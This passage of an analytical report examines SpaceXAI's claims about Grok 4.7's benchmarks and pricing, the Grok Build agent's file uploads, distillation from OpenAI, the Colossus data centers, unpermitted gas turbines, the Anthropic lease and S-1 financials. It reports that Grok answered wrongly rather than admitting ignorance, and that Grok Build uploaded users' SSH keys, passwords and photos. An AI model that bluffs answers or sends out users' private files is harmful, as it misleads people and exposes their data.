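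This table omits GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, which SpaceXAI included only in separate charts for three benchmarks. Grok beat Astra on GDPval, 1,695 points to 1,542, but Deutscher reports that Grok was behind on EEBench. So one of Grok's two first places depends on comparing it with an older OpenAI model. The post also drops the Intelligence Index, which had been the main result for Grok 4.6.

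SpaceXAI's headline claim was that Grok 4.7 is "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models". The price claim is true per token. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1.

However, a model loses some of its price advantage if it writes more tokens per task. A model that charges 30% as much per token as a rival but needs twice as many tokens costs 60% as much per task. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) describes independent tests in which Grok 4.7 wrote far more than Grok 4.6, roughly doubling the cost per task at the highest effort setting. Grok 4.7 may still be cheap, since it cost $4.69 per task on CursorBench, less than either rival in the table. But SpaceXAI ran that comparison and used the rivals' most expensive settings.

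The post gives no evidence for its claim about speed. It contains no speed measurements for any model and doesn't define "comparable". SpaceXAI sells a version of Grok 4.7 with twice the output speed, but at twice the price. That version costs as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for input and 60% as much for output. If the speed claim refers to this version, a customer can't get that speed at half of GPT-5.6 Sol's price.

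### Where Grok stood in late 2026

Grok 4.7 was still the company's current model on 30 November, judging by *Grok 4.7 Handled 20% of Cyber Week AI Orders* (Voss, 2026). It was probably somewhat behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra, the model tied with Fable 5.1 for first place on both main indices. SpaceXAI's own table shows Grok 4.7 behind Fable 5.1 on four of seven benchmarks.

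Artificial Analysis also independently tested the reliability of Grok 4.7's factual answers. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports that Grok answered 47% of the questions correctly on this test, AA-Omniscience, and had a hallucination rate of 29%. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that Grok answered wrongly instead of admitting it didn't know, so it gave wrong answers to about 15% of all questions.

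Old posts and current rankings may use different versions of a test. Grok 4.6's launch post still lists its score as 61, but Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* now lists the same model at 31 because Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a new version. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the new version as nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. For the same reason, Grok 4's score of 73 from July 2025 doesn't mean it is a better model than Grok 4.6.

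### Users' files and Grok Build

SpaceXAI's claims about privacy are harder to check than its scores. On 14 July 2026, users discovered that running Grok Build, the company's coding agent, in a folder could upload everything in it to the company's storage on Google Cloud. One user who had run it in a home directory reported that it uploaded SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers), a password database and personal photos. Musk promised that the company would delete all the data it had received.

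SpaceXAI published the program's source code the next day. In its thread on X, the company said it had kept users' data by default during the early beta, had stopped doing so on 12 July and was now "offering complete user privacy". It also said it had always respected the choice of users who turned uploading off.

Willison examined the code with help from an AI coding agent and found that the current version is consistent with part of this account. The leftover upload code seems to be disabled, and the function for uploading a user's session only returns an error message. He had seen no official explanation of why the program collected so much.

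Publishing the code lets outsiders check what the program does on a user's computer, but not whether SpaceXAI deleted the files on its servers. Users have to take the company's word for that. They also have to take its word on how earlier versions treated people who had opted out, because the company released all 844,530 lines at once, without the history of changes.

### Training on OpenAI's outputs

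In April 2026, Musk testified that Grok was "partly" trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, is a cheap way to give a model some of a stronger one's abilities.

The launch posts for Grok-1, Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 don't mention this, and two of them came out after the testimony. The Grok 4.6 post comes closest. In it, SpaceXAI says it used "curated model-generated data" for reasoning and advanced technical concepts. It doesn't say which models generated that data, but it names its own Grok 4.5 as the source for a later stage of training.

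When xAI released Grok-1's weights in March 2024, it said it had trained the model "from scratch". A distilled model can also fit that description, since the phrase normally means that a developer didn't start from another model's weights. Willison noted at the time that xAI revealed almost nothing about the training data beyond calling it a large amount of text.

The testimony matters most to xAI's account of how it caught up. In "Announcing Grok", the company presented its scores as proof that it could train models "with exceptional efficiency", and in later posts it credited larger training runs and better reinforcement learning. If some of Grok's ability came from OpenAI's models, those explanations are incomplete. The benchmark scores would still be valid, because they measure what Grok can do regardless of how it learned.

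## Do its claims about Colossus and money hold up?

The company's figures for Colossus and its funding rounds are broadly right, but it leaves out a lot, including how the data centers get their power, what Anthropic pays for Colossus 1 and how much the company loses. Readers have to find those details in court papers, news reports and SpaceX's S-1.

### The 122-day build

The company described Colossus mostly outside the news page. In early September 2024, Musk wrote on X that his team had brought a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online over the Labor Day weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote (Fortune, 2024). By April 2025 the company was repeating the 122-day figure on a separate page, x.ai/colossus. The news posts launching Grok 3 and Grok 4 say the models were trained on Colossus, but only the May 2026 post about Anthropic is mainly about Colossus itself.

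Several other sources also give a build time of 122 days. NVIDIA, which isn't a neutral source because it supplied the chips, reported that figure and added that training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, repeats the 122-day figure, as does SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). All of them may have got it from xAI, though, and none explains when the count began.

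The starting point matters because accounts differ on whether Colossus began running in July or September 2024. Both are probably right, with part of the machine training in July and all 100,000 chips online by the start of September. Musk tied the 122 days to the September weekend, so the count starts at the beginning of May. But xAI had settled on the site in March, and if work began soon after, the full job took five months or more. Counting from late March to late July also gives about 122 days, but the machine was probably not yet complete by then.

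The company's description of how Colossus was built is less accurate than its number. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (6 May 2026) describes Colossus as "built from the ground up in record time". Less than four weeks later, SpaceX told investors that it had got the first cluster running so quickly by "repurposing the shell of an existing factory". The factory was a former Electrolux plant of 785,000 square feet.

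Reusing the building probably saved a lot of time. Musk had first heard that a new data center would take 18 to 24 months. In the filing, SpaceX compares its 122 days with about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an undeveloped site. The comparison favors SpaceX because it didn't have to put up the building. Even so, four or five months is very fast for a machine of this size.

### How many chips, and for what?

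xAI's chip counts hold up well. Colossus 1 started with 100,000 GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models), and by late 2024 xAI was doubling that. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and about 30,000 of the newer GB200s, drawing about 300 megawatts. xAI claimed "over 220,000" GPUs in the May 2026 post.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, considers the company's figure roughly consistent with its own estimates. It estimates that the site has computing capacity equivalent to 276,000 H100s and 340 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, and that it cost $12.9 billion.

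It is less clear how well the site suits its original purpose, training Grok. SpaceXAI presented the mix of chips as a strength and praised the cluster's "unprecedented scale" for training, among other uses. But *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the mix made the cluster inefficient for training. According to the article, Anthropic would use the cluster for inference (running finished models to answer users), while Musk prepared Colossus 2 with a single generation of chips.

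The article's headline goes further and claims that Colossus 1 "couldn't be used to train Grok". xAI trained Grok 3 there, so that can't be true of the cluster's whole history. More plausibly, the cluster became harder to use for large training runs as xAI added different chips. SpaceX wrote in its filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

### The gas turbines

The lease post doesn't explain where Colossus gets its electricity. In the S-1, SpaceX writes that it brought both sites online "almost entirely through on-site power generation" and that it relies significantly on natural gas turbines.

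The original grid connection at xAI's Memphis site supplied only 8 megawatts, and the company expected to need 150, so it brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits. The county health department said at the time that it regulated such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts. Thermal images reported in May showed at least 33 of them running.

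The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. The site had received a 150-megawatt grid connection in November 2024, but it kept using turbines, and the county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

By then the company was building Colossus 2, and the dispute had spread across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said in a formal notice to xAI that the company had installed at least 27 turbines there without permits. The turbines could generate 495 megawatts, and the NAACP called them "functionally, an unpermitted power plant".

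The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, arguing that by never applying for a permit, the company avoided a review in which regulators decide the best available pollution controls for a plant. The NAACP also points to the earlier turbines near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood of Memphis, and asks the court for an order against xAI. Gizmodo reports that the lawsuit covers operation between August and December 2025, and that xAI received permission in March 2026 to build a 41-turbine power plant in Southaven. That permission can't settle whether xAI broke the law in 2025.

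xAI's defence is that the turbines are mobile. According to WIRED, state regulators have said that portable turbines can run for a year without a clean air permit, so the company's position isn't just its own invention. But in January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency revised its rules and announced that large gas turbines need permits even for temporary use. In the S-1, SpaceX describes its duty as getting air permits for "permanent combustion equipment", which leaves room for its argument about mobile units.

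The company kept adding turbines after the lawsuit began. WIRED reported in May that 19 new portable units had brought the total at Colossus 2 to 46. It also found that the IPO filing listed $805 million of turbine purchases through 2029 and a pending $2 billion deal for mobile turbines and related items. A deal that large suggests that mobile turbines are more than a brief stopgap.

Particle News, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting, compares 15 permitted turbines with 46 in operation. The comparison is misleading because the permits are for Colossus 1 and the 46 turbines were at Colossus 2. Still, in July 2026 Reuters found 59 turbines at Colossus 2 without federal air permits, more than twice the number in the NAACP's complaint. The US Justice Department intervened in the case.

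SpaceX presents its power plants as an advantage over slower competitors. It also says that it pays for improvements to the local grid and cuts its grid use when the community needs the power. It expects a dedicated gas plant to supply most of Colossus 2's electricity.

The titles and descriptions in SpaceXAI's news index don't mention this dispute. Neither does the full text of the lease post, which the company published only weeks after the lawsuit. The post refers to environmental impact only once, in a claim that data centers in orbit could offer "near-limitless sustainable power with less impact on Earth".

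### What Anthropic is renting

In the lease post, SpaceXAI disclosed the number and types of GPUs. It said Anthropic would use them to serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers and was interested in orbital data centers. It described the deal as "access" to Colossus 1, which could mean any share of the site.

Anthropic's own announcement said that it had agreed to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, more than 300 megawatts. 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl's First Memphis Data Center* points out that SpaceXAI's version left this detail out. Quartz (2026) also reported that the deal covered the full site. Someone who read only SpaceXAI's post wouldn't have known that SpaceXAI was handing over its entire first data center to a competitor.

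The price became public two weeks later, when SpaceX filed its S-1. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while capacity ramps up. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic confirmed the monthly figure and that payments over the full term would total nearly $45 billion.

SpaceX can't count on all of that money. The 90-day notice clause applies after the first three months, so Anthropic's firm commitment may be only about six months of payments, or less than $7.5 billion. The clause also lets SpaceX take the chips back if it needs them for Grok.

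The S-1 also describes larger agreements than the 6 May post, covering about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, roughly 100,000 more than the company announced. The two companies may have added the extra capacity later that month, so the post may have been complete when it came out. But the news index has no later entry about the expansion.

The rent comes to $15 billion in a full year, nearly five times the AI division's 2025 revenue. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that the deal proves the value of the data centers rather than of Grok, because Anthropic would be the last company to rent them if Grok were the source of SpaceX's advantage. SpaceX denies that it is giving anything up and writes that it has enough capacity for both its own models and its customers. Both views can be true, since SpaceX can have chips to spare because it built quickly,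 because demand for Grok is weaker than it hoped, or both.

### The funding rounds

The three funding posts give the size of each round in the title or description. None of those lines includes a valuation. Press reports at the time supplied one:

| Post | Amount raised | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Series B, May 2024 | $6 billion | About $24 billion |
| Series C, December 2024 | $6 billion | About $50 billion |
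| Series E, January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion |

The list has no entry for the approximately $10 billion, half debt and half equity, that xAI raised in mid-2025, between the second and third of these posts. The jump from Series C to Series E is the only hint that something may be missing.

The index entries for xAI's three funding posts don't show that the company borrowed money. This omission matters more than the missing equity because lenders, unlike shareholders, expect repayment even if a company does badly. In the S-1, SpaceX attributes part of the 2025 rise in its interest costs to financing arrangements for GPUs in its AI business.

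In the first three months of 2026, the AI business spent $7.7 billion on capital expenditures, mostly long-lived purchases such as chips and buildings. At that pace, the $20 billion round would pay for less than eight months of such purchases, even if none of it went to salaries or electricity.

xAI also changed its legal form without a post. It began as a benefit corporation, a type of company that commits to considering its effect on society as well as its profits. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by 9 May 2024, 17 days before it announced Series B. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

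Ending the status doesn't prove that xAI behaved differently, and such commitments are often hard to enforce. But anyone who believed xAI had a formal duty to the public was wrong for more than a year. This would have been relevant in Memphis, where people were complaining about pollution from the turbines.

### What the S-1 totals include

For 2025, SpaceX reported $3.2 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $6.4 billion for what it calls its AI segment. An operating loss is what remains when the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, before interest and taxes. The filing also shows how quickly the loss grew:

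| AI segment, in millions | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,620 | $3,201 | $818 |
| Research and development | $1,176 | $5,064 | $2,379 |
| Operating loss | $1,561 | $6,355 | $2,469 |

These totals cover more than Grok, and more than xAI as it existed at the time, because the segment includes the social network X, with its advertising, subscriptions and data licensing. xAI didn't buy X until 28 March 2025, but SpaceX combined the companies' results for earlier periods too, because Musk controlled all of them. The 2025 loss also includes $487 million in restructuring charges from Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, as X was then called. Without those charges, the loss would have been about $5.9 billion.

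Most of the AI segment's revenue came from X's advertising. Morningstar calculates that without it, the segment brought in 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or about $1.25 billion, which is as much as Anthropic now pays in a month. That figure still includes subscriptions to X. At the end of 2025, X's paid plans had about 4.1 million subscribers, while Grok's own plans had about 0.9 million.

### Why a filing is stronger evidence

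US law treats an S-1 much more strictly than a news post. If an S-1 misstates or omits an important fact, people who bought shares in the offering can sue, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. FOD News' *SpaceX IPO Filing Warns Orbital Debris Could Render Starlink’s Orbits ‘Unusable’* points out that this gives companies a strong reason to disclose real threats to their business. Outside accountants also audit the annual results in an S-1.

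Investors can sue over a misleading news post too, but they usually have to show that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague praise as ordinary salesmanship. SpaceX expressly excludes the contents of its website from the prospectus.

The company was more careful about user numbers in the S-1 than in the Series E post. In the post, xAI claimed about 600 million monthly active users across X and Grok. In the S-1, SpaceX gives about 520 million for the end of December 2025, of whom 89 million used Grok's AI features. Part of the gap may come from different methods. SpaceX explains that it counted only registered users and tried not to count anyone twice, while xAI's post doesn't explain how it counted them.

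SpaceX is also more cautious about Colossus in the filing. On x.ai/colossus, the company had claimed to have the largest AI training platform in the world, but it told investors that it operates "what we believe to be the largest AI training data center clusters". A statement of belief is harder to prove false, so this wording also protects the company.

An S-1 is still a document for selling shares, and SpaceX decides much of what goes into it. Morningstar found that SpaceX had deleted a cost disclosure that appeared in an earlier draft. But Morningstar could compare the two versions because the regulator publishes them, whereas SpaceXSI can rewrite a news post without keeping the old one on its site.
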